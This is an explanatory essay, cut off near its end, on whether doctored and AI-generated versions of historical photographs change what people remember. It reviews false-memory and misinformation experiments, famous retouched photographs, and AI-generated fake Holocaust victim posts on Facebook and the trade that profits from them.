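# Can altered and AI-generated versions of famous historical images change what people remember?

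## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

An iconic image is a photograph or film clip that many people recognise and take to stand for a historical event. One of the most familiar comes from June 1989, when Chinese soldiers used tanks and gunfire to put down the protest in Beijing's Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people. On 5 June a man stood alone on a nearby avenue and blocked a column of tanks. Jeff Widener of the Associated Press photographed him, and the picture, usually called "Tank Man", has come to stand for the whole crackdown.

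The psychologists Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus made another version of the picture for an experiment, adding throngs of people along the tanks' route, as the online magazine Slate described. In *Changing History* (2007), they reported that Italian volunteers who saw the crowded version gave higher estimates of the number of protesters than those who saw the original. The crowded version is a doctored photograph, a real photograph in which someone has added, removed or changed details. The wider term, altered depiction, covers any picture or video that shows a real past event differently from the record, whether someone edited an existing image or generated a new one. Doctoring a photograph well used to take skill. Image and video generators, AI systems that turn a written request into a picture or a clip, have removed most of the need for that skill.

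The Italian volunteers gave different answers after seeing a different picture. Whether the picture changed what they remembered depends on what "remember" means. In ordinary speech it can mean at least four things: recollecting, believing, recognising, and sharing an account of the past with other people.

### Recollection, belief, recognition and shared account

To recollect something is to relive it in the mind. A bystander on the avenue in 1989 might recollect the noise of the tanks, while a viewer in Italy might recollect watching them on television in a living room.

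Believing that something happened needs no such experience. People may believe that they ate breakfast on a certain morning because they always eat breakfast, or because somebody told them so, and have no memory of the meal. *The role of belief in occurrence within autobiographical memory*, by Scoboria, Jackson and colleagues, gives this example and tests how distinct belief and recollection are. The researchers had 293 students recall events from their own lives and rate each one. In a second study, they asked participants for an event they remembered and believed in, one they believed in without remembering it, and one they still seemed to remember but no longer believed had happened. Belief and recollection were distinct in both studies. Perceptual detail, emotion and a sense of reliving the event predicted recollection but not belief. The event's plausibility strongly predicted belief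 and only weakly predicted recollection.

People can be wrong about the past in more than one way. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. With a false belief about the past, a person accepts that such a thing happened but has no experience of remembering it. A nonbelieved memory is a memory-like experience that continues after the person has stopped believing the event took place.

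Belief is easier to change than recollection. Scoboria and colleagues review experiments in which people's belief in an invented event rose quickly once they heard that a relative or a credible expert vouched for it, while their recollection hardly changed. To produce false recollections, researchers had to have people repeatedly try to remember the event and picture it. Those experiments concerned people's own lives, so applying them to public events is an inference, but they suggest that a single look at an altered photograph would produce a false belief more readily than a false memory.

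Recognition is the judgement that one has seen a picture before, and it is weak evidence of what the person thinks happened. Someone might recognise the crowded Tank Man from social media and know that it is fake, or not recognise it and still be sure that crowds lined the avenue. People can also know something without remembering how they learned it. The eyewitness study *Who Said What?* distinguishes this "knowing" from "remembering".

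Collective memory is the version of the past that members of a community share and that shapes how the community sees itself. Sociologists and psychologists have several theories of it. It can differ from the historical record even when no images are involved. According to Slate, after the Tiananmen Square massacre the Chinese government told its citizens that the dissidents had assaulted the soldiers, and made people repeat this version in public seminars.

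### Events that people know only from pictures

Most people alive now did not witness the events shown in iconic images such as the Tank Man photograph, so their "memory" of those events comes from news coverage, films, school lessons and conversations.

This limits what an experiment on famous events can show. A psychologist who stages an accident on film and later asks about it knows exactly what the participants saw. Nobody knows what each Italian volunteer had seen or read about Tiananmen before the experiment. A volunteer who had no idea how many people took part might look at the crowded photograph and give a high figure. That volunteer would be reasoning from the available evidence, and photographs are usually good evidence, but the photograph would not have overwritten a memory.

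Researchers therefore use different words for what the pictures change. In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash applied the method of the Tiananmen experiment to two British events and wrote mainly of "beliefs", which is the safer word, even though the instructions told participants to answer only from memory. Nash also notes that participants in these experiments answered only moments after seeing the picture.

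Age also matters. Someone who followed the news in 1989 has an earlier impression that an altered copy could interfere with. A teenager who sees the crowded version first learns something false, which may be just as bad but is not a changed memory.

### Memory as reconstruction

When people remember an event, they put together an account from what they perceived, what they know about similar events, and what they have heard since. In the classic demonstration, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974), 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents and estimated how fast the cars were going. Only the verb in the question varied. The mean estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the verb was "smashed into", 34.0 when it was "hit", and 31.8 when it was "contacted". The true speeds had much less influence. For four staged crashes at 20 to 40 miles per hour,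 the mean estimates all fell between 36 and 40.

A higher speed estimate need not mean a changed memory. A student who hesitates between 30 and 40 may choose 40 because of the verb, a possibility Loftus and Palmer raised themselves. In a second experiment, they showed 150 students a film of a crash, then asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question, and 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, against seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed. The difference between the verbs was smaller among students who had given similar speed estimates, but it remained, so the verb had affected more than the estimates. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a person perceives and what they hear afterwards merge over time, until they can no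 longer tell which details came from which source.

This result helped start research on the misinformation effect, the change in what people report about an event after they meet misleading information about it. Researchers can measure only the reports and have to infer memory from them. In this study, two-thirds of the "smashed" group answered the broken-glass question correctly, and the students who ticked "yes" may have pictured the glass or deduced it from a violent crash.

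The effect of the verb has also proved hard to reproduce. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, ran the test online with 1,204 Americans. They found no overall difference in speed estimates between "smashed" and "hit", or even between "smashed" and "contacted". At least three earlier attempts had also failed. Exploratory analyses by Holmes and colleagues suggested that the verb had more influence on people who wrote only a short description of the crash, which would fit the idea that less detailed memories are easier to change. Their study used one clip, whereas the original speed test used seven, and they did not bring participants back a week later to ask about glass. The 1974 study still clearly illustrates how reconstruction might work, but it is a poor guide to how strong the effect is.

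Better evidence comes from a different experiment, about a traffic sign, which Loftus and colleagues published in 1978. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated it online in *The misinformation effect*. Participants watched a car accident the researchers had created in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In a second session, they read statements, supposedly from other witnesses, that described the sign correctly, described it wrongly or didn't mention it. On a test with two options, misled participants picked the correct sign less often than the control group.

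Wiechert and colleagues then tested how much of this effect was memory and how much was participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They offered four options and had people bet points according to their confidence. The effect shrank but remained, so compliance explains part of it. In a third study, they presented the misleading version before the original event, and the effect disappeared. This favours the view that later information overwrites or blocks what came before, although they caution that the order itself may have produced the result. If the same held for photographs, it would matter a good deal whether a person saw the genuine Tank Man photograph before or after the altered one with a crowd. It may not, because these participants had watched the event and received the misinformation in words.

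### Source monitoring

Merged information misleads people only if they lose track of where each piece came from. Source monitoring is the process of judging where a remembered detail came from. People have to infer this from the detail's features, such as the time and place associated with it, its colours and sounds, its meaning and emotional tone, and traces of their own thinking. In an example from the research paper *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers hearing a news story but has no pictures to go with it will probably decide it came from the radio. People also go by plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a person who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it suits the paper's politics, without remembering seeing it there.

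Suppose someone saw a version of the Tank Man photo on a phone last year that had been altered to add a crowd. When asked about Tiananmen, this person pictures a dense crowd beside the tanks. The image is visually detailed and does not feel imagined, so the person assumes it came from somewhere, perhaps the 1989 news, a documentary or the phone. A crowd seems plausible at a mass protest, and the documentary seems the most likely source, so the person concludes that the crowd was really there. Only this last step is wrong, since the image itself may be an accurate memory of the altered copy.

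*External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* explains false memories from suggestion in the same way: people mistake something suggested by another person, such as a police officer, for something they experienced. Nash adds that protesters and riot police in a doctored picture may remind viewers of unrest they saw at other events or on television, which they then misremember as part of the pictured event. In that case, the false detail need not come from the altered picture.

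Iconic images make this kind of judgement hard. Remembering where something came from is generally harder than recognising it, as *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes, and people are even less accurate when the sources closely resemble each other. A genuine photograph and its altered copy are nearly identical, and people see both on the same screens. Even remembering the source correctly doesn't always help, because one source can contain both fact and fiction. *Memory of Fictional Information* makes this point about children's books, and it applies equally to social media feeds.

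### From an altered picture to an altered past

Reconstruction and source monitoring explain how one person could come away with a wrong idea of 1989. For an altered depiction to change what a society remembers, much more has to happen:

1. Someone makes the alteration.
2. People see it.
3. The memory or belief of some of those people changes.
4. The change lasts.
5. Others come to share it.
6. The original record fails to correct it.

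Each link needs its own evidence. It is easy to show that an alteration exists and fairly easy to show that it circulates. In September 2023 the top Google result for "tank man" was an AI-generated selfie of the man in front of the tanks. 404 Media's *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square "Tank Man" Is AI Generated* (2023) and PetaPixel's *AI Image of Tiananmen Square's Tank Man Rises to the Top* (2023) both traced it to a Reddit forum for AI images. The episode establishes the first link and makes the second very probable, but it provides no evidence that anyone came to believe the man took a selfie.

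Commentators often skip the middle links of the chain. In *Never Forget, AI Slop Is Polluting 9/11 History on the Internet*, Novak (2026) reported on a viral AI-generated picture that purports to show one of Welles Crowther's rescues in the World Trade Center. Crowther, a 24-year-old trader and volunteer firefighter, helped to save at least a dozen people there before he died. Novak presented the picture as an example of how fabricated images could distort the collective memory of 9/11 for generations. That may be right, but the picture's popularity is evidence only that people saw it. To establish the third link, researchers have to compare people who saw the picture with similar people who did not. To establish the fourth, they have to question both groups again after weeks or years.

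The fifth link extends the argument from individuals to communities, which laboratory methods are least able to study. Slate quotes Loftus asking of slanted textbooks and authoritarian regimes' tampering with photographs, "Are these simply memory distortion techniques applied on a grander scale?" Her question is fair, but experiments on individuals cannot answer it. A government can also do far more than show people a picture, for example by making them recite its version of events in seminars.

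The last link depends on whether people can find the genuine record and tell that it is genuine, so archives and their tests of authenticity matter here. Errors are sometimes corrected, as when Google removed the Tank Man selfie after 404 Media asked about it. But people now also use chatbots to check what they have seen, and according to Novak, chatbots identified the fake picture of Crowther as genuine.

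## What counts as altering a historical image

Read strictly, the term "altered depiction" covers almost every old photograph in a schoolbook, because a picture editor has cropped it or the film recorded a coloured scene in black and white. A photograph is evidence of what stood in front of one lens at one moment, and each kind of alteration destroys or obscures part of that evidence. Only some alterations leave traces that an attentive viewer can notice.

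### Kinds of alteration

Retouchers have added and removed details for almost as long as photographers have made prints. Removing a person or thing erases the evidence that it was there. An addition, such as the crowd in the doctored Tank Man photograph, covers whatever was behind it and shows the viewer something false. Viewers can't detect a good alteration by looking closely, so they need another print to compare. Ordinary phone apps now let anyone make such edits, and *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that can erase a person or change the time of day.

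A restaged picture is presented as a record of an event, but the people in it were repeating the event for the camera or performing one that never took place. Everything in front of the lens was really there, so inspecting the negative won't reveal the restaging. Viewers can learn of it only from the photographer, other pictures of the same day or documents.

Strictly speaking, a genuine photograph whose caption gives a false place, date or name is not an altered depiction, because nobody edited or generated the image. It can still mislead readers just as much as an altered one, and they can discover the error only by tracing the photograph back to its original caption.

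Colourising adds information to a black-and-white image. The film recorded brightness but almost nothing about colour, so colourisers have to rely on other evidence, such as a surviving uniform, or guess, as they usually must with a child's dress. A viewer who knows that colour film was rare before the 1950s can work out that the colour was added later, but not which colours are based on research.

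Upscaling enlarges a picture and fills in missing detail. App makers often market it as "restoration", a word that used to mean repairing scratches and fading. Software built on an image generator adds detail typical of similar pictures, so a blurred face gains eyelashes that may not be the sitter's. Wu and colleagues cite analyses by practitioners in which even slight "enhancement" made faces look more alike. These changes are hard for viewers to notice because the result looks like a better copy of the same photograph.

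Animating a still image turns one recorded instant into several seconds of video, and the software makes up how the person moved and sometimes what they said. A viewer can be sure the footage is invented only by knowing that no film exists. Roland Meyer, who studies digital image cultures at two Zurich universities, describes an easy case in Inside IT's *Wie generative KI unser Bild der Geschichte verändert* (2026). Clips on social media show Karl Marx lecturing on profit and exploitation, although he died in 1883, twelve years before the Lumière brothers presented their film apparatus in Paris. The same account has posted clips of Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault, but real recordings of both exist, so the dates when they lived don't show that the clips are fake. The owner mentions "AI magic" in the account's description, which can alert viewers who read it.

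Meyer argues that inventing a scene or a person, which needs no original, still erases a gap in the historical record. Gaps have historical causes, and a missing picture ought to make people ask why it is missing. His example is *Versäumte Bilder* ("Missed Pictures"), a German exhibition whose makers used AI to picture undocumented scenes from the lives of women scientists. These included the botanist and geneticist Elisabeth Schiemann, who was active in the resistance to the Nazis and became a professor only at 65. The generated pictures of her youth hardly resemble the few surviving photographs. They show a generic young woman dancing along a Berlin street, and critics remarked that such pictures made the real scientists invisible a second time. Meyer attributes the generic look to the training material. Image generators are trained on advertising, stock photographs and film stills as well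 as historical documents, and they do not separate these sources.

Whether viewers can recognise an invented image depends a good deal on the period it shows. They won't mistake a video of the Black Death for real footage, but they could mistake an invented black-and-white picture of a prisoner in 1944 for a real photograph, because cameras existed by then.

### Four disputed photographs

Real cases seldom fit a single category, and the same technique can be used to deceive viewers or just to tidy up a picture. Four well-documented photographs show to what extent the technique determines whether the result is a falsehood, an interpretation or a courtesy to the viewer.

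A 1937 photograph shows Stalin walking beside the Moscow–Volga Canal with Vyacheslav Molotov, Kliment Voroshilov and Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police. Yezhov lost his post the following year, and his former colleagues shot him in 1940. Retouchers then replaced him with canal water. David King, a British collector, reproduced both versions in *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997), along with many similar pairs. The altered version is plainly false because it changes who stood with whom, which is the main thing a group photograph of leaders records.

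Some Soviet viewers knew that people had been removed from pictures and kept quiet. Owning a picture of a disgraced official was dangerous, and the artist Alexander Rodchenko, for example, inked over faces in his own copy of a book he had designed about Uzbekistan. A reader born twenty years later had no earlier version of the picture to compare.

The photograph of a Soviet flag over the Reichstag, the German parliament building, is harder to judge. Soldiers first put up a flag there on the night of 30 April 1945. Yevgeny Khaldei took his picture on 2 May, after the fighting for the building had ended. He had brought the flag from Moscow, where his uncle had sewn it from red tablecloths, and he asked soldiers he met to raise it. One of them appeared to be wearing a watch on each wrist, which suggested looting, and Khaldei scratched one off the negative. Some have argued that the object he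 removed was an army compass. He also thickened the smoke over the city in a later version. Soviet officials credited two other soldiers with capturing the roof, and many people mistook the men in the photograph for them.

This one picture combines restaging, retouching and a false identification. The staged raising is a fair interpretation of events, since the army had taken the building and flown a flag on it, though viewers ought to know it is a re-enactment. Scratching out the watch is a small falsehood because it removed possible evidence of looting, which Soviet soldiers did commit in Berlin.

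On 4 May 1970 the Ohio National Guard shot dead four students at Kent State University during an anti-war protest. John Filo, a student, photographed 14-year-old Mary Ann Vecchio screaming as she knelt beside the body of Jeffrey Miller. A fence post behind her seems to stick out of her head. Some years later an unidentified editor painted out the post, and magazines including *Time* and *Life* printed that version, *Life* as late as 1995. Of the four alterations, this one is the closest to harmless, because the post is a distraction and removing it doesn't mislead anyone about who fired or who died. However, nobody told readers about the change, and the post could help a researcher work out where people stood that day.

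The last case began as colourising. At S-21, a Khmer Rouge prison in Phnom Penh, guards photographed thousands of people whom the regime went on to torture and, with very few exceptions, kill. In April 2021 *Vice* published portraits from the prison that the Irish artist Matt Loughrey had coloured, with an interview. Several of the prisoners were smiling, and Loughrey put this down to nervousness. People who knew the original photographs compared them with his versions and found no smiles in the originals. Cambodia's culture ministry demanded that the pictures come down, and *Vice* withdrew the article within days, acknowledging that the manipulation went beyond colour.

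Colouring the portraits would only have been an interpretation, and many viewers would have welcomed it. The added smiles falsified the one thing these portraits preserve, how the prisoners looked at their jailers. *Vice* told its readers about the colouring, which made things worse because it gave them reason to assume that everything else came from the originals.

Changing a fence post and changing a smile can alter equally few pixels, but the edits differ in whether people look to the photograph to learn that detail. Wu and colleagues asked 12 people in Australia to edit personal photographs with an image generator, and the participants drew a similar line. They changed surroundings readily but resisted edits that touched a person's identity, above all the face. They also cared more about whether a picture matched how the moment had felt than whether it was accurate. That may be harmless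 in a family album, but Loughrey's smiles show that it can do harm in portraits of strangers.

### Invented victims

Most of the altered depictions that now concern Holocaust memorials are invented outright, and the rest are "restorations" that keep little of the original. The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum on the site of the former camp, posts daily about victims, with their archival photographs. In May 2025 it condemned the Facebook page "90's History", whose owners were copying the biographies from these posts and replacing the photographs with AI-generated ones.

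Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* compared some of the pairs. The Memorial had posted a grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz in 1942, and the page's owners replaced it with a polished, stylised portrait. They made up a birthday scene with a cake for Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish child murdered in the camp. Another picture showed the camp orchestra in a pristine hall.

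Some posts did not depict a real person. BSS's *Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025) describes one that showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle, said to be Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust remembrance centre, has a record of a girl of that name, but she lived in western Germany and died in Sobibor. The Memorial found no trace of another girl, "Yvette Kahn", in victims' databases. *Holocaust for Sale* (2025), by the Russian-language fact-checkers Provereno, collects several different faces for one Bluma Kestenberg, supposedly born in Kraków in 1928. Yad Vashem's database lists two women of that name, born in 1889 and 1909.

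A reader who sees the tricycle post without the archival record has almost no way to tell that it is false. DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (2025) reports that many users can identify such images as fake, while experts warn that others are deceived. But a person who spots a generated face may still believe the biography under it, which in these posts is often false too.

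Paweł Sawicki, the Memorial's spokesman, also fears that the fakes will help Holocaust deniers. If there are fake victims, he told reporters in remarks that NDTV published, "perhaps someone could claim that the whole thing is made up". Sawicki told the BBC that by August 2025 people were already commenting under the Memorial's own posts that the photographs were AI-generated, though he gave no numbers. JNS's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims* reports the Memorial's further claim that fabricating faces "reshapes" memory. The Memorial's statement gives no evidence for this claim about what viewers come to remember, but its objection that the pictures disrespect the dead does not depend on it.

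The posts multiplied anyway. Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, said in a CBS News report (2026) that early examples appeared in spring 2025 and that by the end of the year some sites were posting such content once a minute. In an open letter in January 2026, German memorials asked the platforms to act. On 9 August 2026 the Auschwitz Memorial renewed its call, this time asking for restrictions on any post that illustrates a Holocaust story with AI-generated images. It wrote on X that such pictures "replace authentic historical evidence with fiction".

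By then spammers had started making posts about survivors, some of them still alive. For *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, a fact-check for the Australian Associated Press, Summers (2026) showed one such post to its subject, Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland. Kraus said the vintage photograph, supposedly of him aged eight, showed somebody else. He wore glasses at that age. The post said he was born in Czechoslovakia in 1936 and that the Nazis deported his family to Theresienstadt and then Auschwitz. None of that is true. The family was on a train to Auschwitz that changed course after bombing destroyed a bridge, as Kraus recounted in a 2020 memoir. He said of the post, "It is made up, but not totally."

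Relatives had to check the pictures of people who had died. Olga Horak survived five camps and died in 2024, and her grandson said that a portrait of her at 18 was "absolutely not my grandmother". The son of Eddie Jaku, author of *The Happiest Man on Earth*, said the same of pictures that supposedly showed his father as a boy. A picture of Regina Zielinski, whom the Nazis sent to Sobibor at 17, seems to derive from a photograph of a different survivor. Somebody could contradict the spammers in these cases because the people had living relatives, a memoir or a public reputation, but most victims of the Holocaust have nobody left to do so.

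### One hundred Facebook posts

Journalists and memorial staff mostly report the examples they happen to come across. For a more systematic picture, Possin collected 100 Facebook posts with AI-generated scenes from concentration camps, half of them images and half videos. The foundation that runs Hamburg's memorials published the report, *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history"), in September 2026. "AI slop" is the common name for low-quality generated content that people post in bulk.

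Possin found the posts, dated 1 June to 7 August 2026, by searching for Neuengamme, the concentration camp near Hamburg. When the recent results ran out, he filled the sample with posts suggested by Facebook's algorithm and posts from general searches for concentration camps. He then coded each post for its setting, people, objects, style and caption, and for any sign that AI had made it.

The most common theme, in 33% of posts, was solidarity among prisoners, who were shown sharing bread, holding hands or passing small parcels to the resistance. Portraits of single prisoners appeared in 30%, grateful prisoners meeting their Allied liberators in 28%, and children in 24%. A post could have more than one theme. Only 18% focused on the perpetrators and 10% on forced labour, and dead or badly injured prisoners appeared in 11%. Possin interprets the posts as mainly hopeful, heroic tales of liberation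 and solidarity set against great suffering, though he did not count how many were hopeful.

Possin also concludes that such posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down. Meyer thinks they do play it down, by turning real crimes into consumable content. Possin's figures give Meyer some support, because images in which prisoners mostly embrace and rarely die make the camps look milder than they were. Possin suggests that the posts may show few bodies out of respect for the dead or because of Facebook's strict rules on violence.

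Most of the still images imitated ordinary press photography, while the videos looked more like feature films, with smooth camera movements and more colour. Across the whole sample, 61 posts were black and white and seven were sepia. Many captions had the tone of a memorial's own posts. The median caption was 104 words long, and 82% of captions named a place.

Facebook's owner, Meta, had marked 34 of the 100 posts as AI-generated. The videos fared much worse than the images:

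| Sign that AI made the post | Images (50) | Videos (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Label from the platform | 52% | 16% |
| Watermark of an AI provider | 2% | 26% |
| No sign at all, even in prominent user comments | 34% | 48% |

In one post out of five, users themselves pointed out in the comments that AI had been used. Experiments are needed to test whether a label changes what readers believe.

These percentages describe Possin's collection and may not hold for Facebook as a whole. He assembled it by hand and gave priority to posts about the Neuengamme camp, though he included only 15 of them. He also avoided taking too many posts from the busiest accounts, so prolific spammers are probably under-represented. The 16% for videos is only eight clips, and a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. Possin calls the work an exploratory snapshot and says a larger study should test its findings.

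The posts in his sample were far from viral, with a median of 115 likes and a maximum of 2,307. The 60 accounts behind them mattered because they posted so much, with new posts appearing by the hour. Other fakes have spread much further, and the BBC found some with tens of thousands of likes and shares.

Views are just as unevenly distributed on TikTok, on a much larger scale. *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (Brolich and Neovesky, 2026) reports data on 5,565 English-language "history POV" videos from 2025, in which the viewer seems to wake up inside a historical event. The median video had 876 views, but together they had 765 million, and one reached 67.6 million. The videos are openly fictional, and their creators say they want to arouse curiosity, but comments on the Holocaust videos contained disproportionately more hate speech and disinformation than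 comments on videos about the Black Death.

### Who makes the posts, and for what money

Possin did not try to identify the people behind the 60 accounts he studied. Reporters who looked into similar accounts found people working for money, mostly in poorer countries. Summers used Meta's page information to trace most of the accounts featuring Australian survivors to Pakistan. The BBC tracked many of the pictures to a group of creators in Pakistan who worked together closely, and found similar accounts in India, Vietnam, Thailand and Nigeria. Provereno examined nearly a dozen pages and found separate ventures that stole each other's successful posts, with no single network behind them. Both findings may be right, since independent operators can share tips in the same Facebook groups.

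The money comes from Meta's content monetisation programme, which pays invited users according to the views and reactions their posts receive. Using outside experts' rate of about $0.0065 per reaction, comment or share, Provereno estimated that one successful "90's History" post on Holocaust victims could have earned around $77, while most creators make $10 to $20 a day. It could not confirm that these pages were in the programme. One Pakistani creator posted screenshots supposedly showing $20,000 in earnings from several such schemes, but the BBC could not verify them.

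Fazal Rahman, who makes his living from these schemes in Pakistan, told the BBC that a view from the West pays about eight times as much as one from Asia, and that a page with 300,000 followers could bring in $1,000 a month. The higher rate would explain why 99 of Possin's 100 posts were aimed at English speakers. It also explains the trade in old pages, because a page that already has Western followers saves months of work. "90's History" belonged to the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office until 2024. Another page, still named after a pub in north-east England, had 23,000 followers and a manager in Sri Lanka. The pub's staff told reporters that hackers had taken it.

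Making these posts takes little effort. Creators take names from Yad Vashem's open database and stories that have already moved people from the Auschwitz Memorial's posts. They rewrite the stories with a chatbot, add a generated picture and publish, on some pages up to 50 times a day. In one instructional video that the BBC saw, the creator asked a chatbot for important historical events to use, and its suggestions included the Holocaust. Rahman, who makes no Holocaust pictures himself but belongs to the same Facebook groups as people who do, did not at first know what "Holocaust" meant.

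Mykola Makhortykh, who studies AI and Holocaust memory at the University of Bern, writes in Politik & Kultur that the makers' motives probably range from self-expression and profit to genocide denial, and that anonymity often hides those motives. He also points to artists and activists who use generated historical material for good purposes, including in a film university's project on the Auschwitz laundry.

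Meta told the Memorial in 2025 that the "90's History" posts broke none of its rules. After the BBC sent Meta a list of profiles, the company removed several pages and groups, including some that the Memorial had reported in June. It cited spam, impersonation and the trading of pages, but still said the fake pictures did not violate its content policies.

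## Experiments with doctored photographs

Memorial staff and fact-checkers can show that a fake picture of Auschwitz exists and that thousands of people saw it. To learn whether it changes what viewers remember, researchers have to show people such a picture under controlled conditions and question them afterwards. Psychologists were doing this with ordinary photo-editing software long before image generators existed, and writers on the subject still rely mostly on three of their studies, published in 2002, 2007 and 2013. The 2002 study concerned a hot air balloon ride rather than a historical event.

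### A balloon ride that never happened

Wade, Garry, Read and colleagues (2002), in *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, studied 20 students in New Zealand who had never been up in a hot air balloon. A relative of each student secretly confirmed this and gave the researchers photographs of the student at the age of four to eight. The researchers kept three photographs of real events, such as birthday parties and family holidays, and made a fourth by using Photoshop to paste the child and at least one family member into a picture of a balloon. They chose ballooning because any child in New Zealand might have done it, and the family would be sure to know whether they had.

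Kimberley Wade interviewed each student three times over 7 to 16 days. She told them the study was about how and why people reminisce, showed them the four photographs one at a time, and asked for everything they could remember about each. She told those who remembered nothing that many people can't recall childhood events at first because they haven't thought about them for so long. If a few minutes of concentration did not help, she used guided imagery, asking the students to close their eyes, imagine being back in the balloon, and think about who was with them, what the weather was like and what they saw over the side of the basket. They also took copies of the photographs home, and she asked them to spend a few minutes each night trying to recall the events they had not remembered.

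Five raters, including Wade and her co-author Maryanne Garry, then sorted the answers into four categories. Students with a clear false memory said they remembered the ride and consistently added details that the photograph did not show. Those with a partial false memory elaborated on the photograph, for instance by describing their feelings or naming who was there, without claiming to remember the ride. The raters classified students as trying to recall if they described images of a ride but did not call them memories. The rest had no memory of a ride and did not try to recall one. The raters agreed on 85% of the classifications and put the disputed ones in the more conservative category.

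| Category | First interview | Third interview | Average confidence that the ride happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear false memory | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| Partial false memory | 6 | 6 | 25% |
| Trying to recall | 3 | 5 | 20% |
| No memory | 10 | 5 | 0% |

The figure people usually quote from this study is 50%, which combines four clear memories and six partial ones among 20 participants. The clear memories alone come to 20%. With so few participants, either figure could be well off. A result of 10 out of 20, for example, is compatible with a true rate between about 27% and 73%.

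The confidence ratings matter more than the headline number. On average, students with partial memories thought there was only a 25% chance that the ride had happened. Students gave a higher average rating, 42%, to real childhood events that they could not recall at all. Even the four students with clear memories of the ride averaged 67%, compared with 91% for real events that students recalled.

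The transcripts illustrate the categories. One student, S.B., had "no memory whatsoever" at the first interview. By the third, S.B. placed the ride at a local school, remembered a charge of about ten dollars, thought it was a Saturday, and was "pretty certain that mum is down on the ground taking a photo". That last detail could be a deduction rather than a memory, since somebody must have taken the picture. F.J., whom the raters coded as partial, could see a road, people and a big paddock, but said, "I don't know whether that's just me thinking that I have been." F.J. was still source monitoring, trying to work out whether these images came from memory or imagination.

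### How much of this was the photograph

Every student in the balloon study saw a fake photograph, and everyone who couldn't remember the pictured event received the same encouragement and imagery exercises. Because there was no comparison group, the study alone can't show how much the photograph contributed to false memories.

No student reported remembering the ride on first seeing the photograph, but seven did after prompting, by the end of the first interview. On average, fewer than 30% of students' statements about the ride contained anything visible in the photograph. Most of the rest came from the imagery exercises, imagination and real events. Wade and her colleagues suspected that the photograph worked mainly as proof that the ride had happened. Students often said something like "Well, it's a photograph, so it must have happened", and then tried to remember it.

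Other experiments come closer to separating the effect of a photograph from that of repeated interviewing, which produces some false memories even without a photograph. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, a review of this line of research, describes an experiment in which Hyman and colleagues asked 51 students about an invented childhood mishap, such as spilling a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding. None of the students recalled it at the first interview, but 17.6% did at the second and 25.4% at the third.

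*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, by the British psychologists Brewin and Andrews, tabulates another punch-bowl experiment, which tested guided imagery with 65 students. Of those who only thought about the event, 12% reported some recollection of it, compared with 36% of those who also imagined it.

Genuine photographs can also encourage false memories when they accompany an invented story. In *True Photographs and False Memories* (2004), Lindsay and colleagues asked 45 students to remember two real events from their schooldays and an invented prank in which they had put Slime, a green toy goo, in a teacher's desk. They also gave 23 of the students, chosen at random, their real class photographs from the years in question, which showed nothing of the prank. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that 23% of students formed false memories of the prank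 without the photograph and 65% with it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Photoshop Your Past* gives slightly under half and more than 70% for the same experiment, presumably because it includes weaker reports. The gap is large on either count, and the photograph is the likely cause because students were assigned to the groups at random.

A fake photograph alone seems less likely to create false memories than a fake story alone. In *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words* (2005), Garry and Wade gave people either a fake photograph or a fake written account, and the written accounts produced more false memories. Simply Psychology's study guide *False Memory In Psychology* uses the earlier balloon experiment to call a false image "arguably more powerful than a story alone". Wade and her colleagues noted that their 50% rate of false memories in that experiment was higher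 than most rates from studies using stories, but said that the methods differed too much for a comparison.

A possible explanation in the 2002 paper is that a doctored photograph contains many details, any of which can give it away, as when someone recognises the picture of their father from another snapshot. A short written account leaves most of the scene to the reader's imagination, so there is less in it to contradict.

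The Facebook posts that Possin collected pair a picture with a caption, typically of about 100 words, so they resemble the Slime experiment more than a bare photograph does. But unlike the participants in that experiment, readers of the posts are not trying to remember their own childhoods, and nobody coaches them.

Coaching is a large part of the method. *Unringing the bell* describes a study in which Oeberst and colleagues varied the amount of coaching. Under "minimal suggestion", interviewers built rapport and told participants that their parents had supplied the events. Under "massive suggestion", they also used guided imagery, took participants back mentally to the scene, responded encouragingly to any details and urged them to try harder. Wade's interviews had much in common with the massive version.

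### What counts as a memory

Critics of this research mostly accept the transcripts but object to how researchers count them. Brewin and Andrews distinguish between believing that an event happened, having some experience of recollecting it, and being confident that the experience is a memory. Across the studies they reviewed, an average of 47% of participants had some recollective experience of the invented event, but only 15% had experiences likely to qualify as full memories. The balloon study found similar rates, 50% on the looser count and 20% on the stricter one.

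The difference matters in court. Andrews and Brewin (2025) point out in *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* that people often cite the supposed ease of implanting whole memories to cast doubt on a plaintiff's testimony.

The sharpest debate has been over the best-known study of the kind, which Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published in 1995. They gave 24 adults a false account of getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, and a quarter of them reported some memory of it. In a 2023 replication with 123 participants, 35% did.

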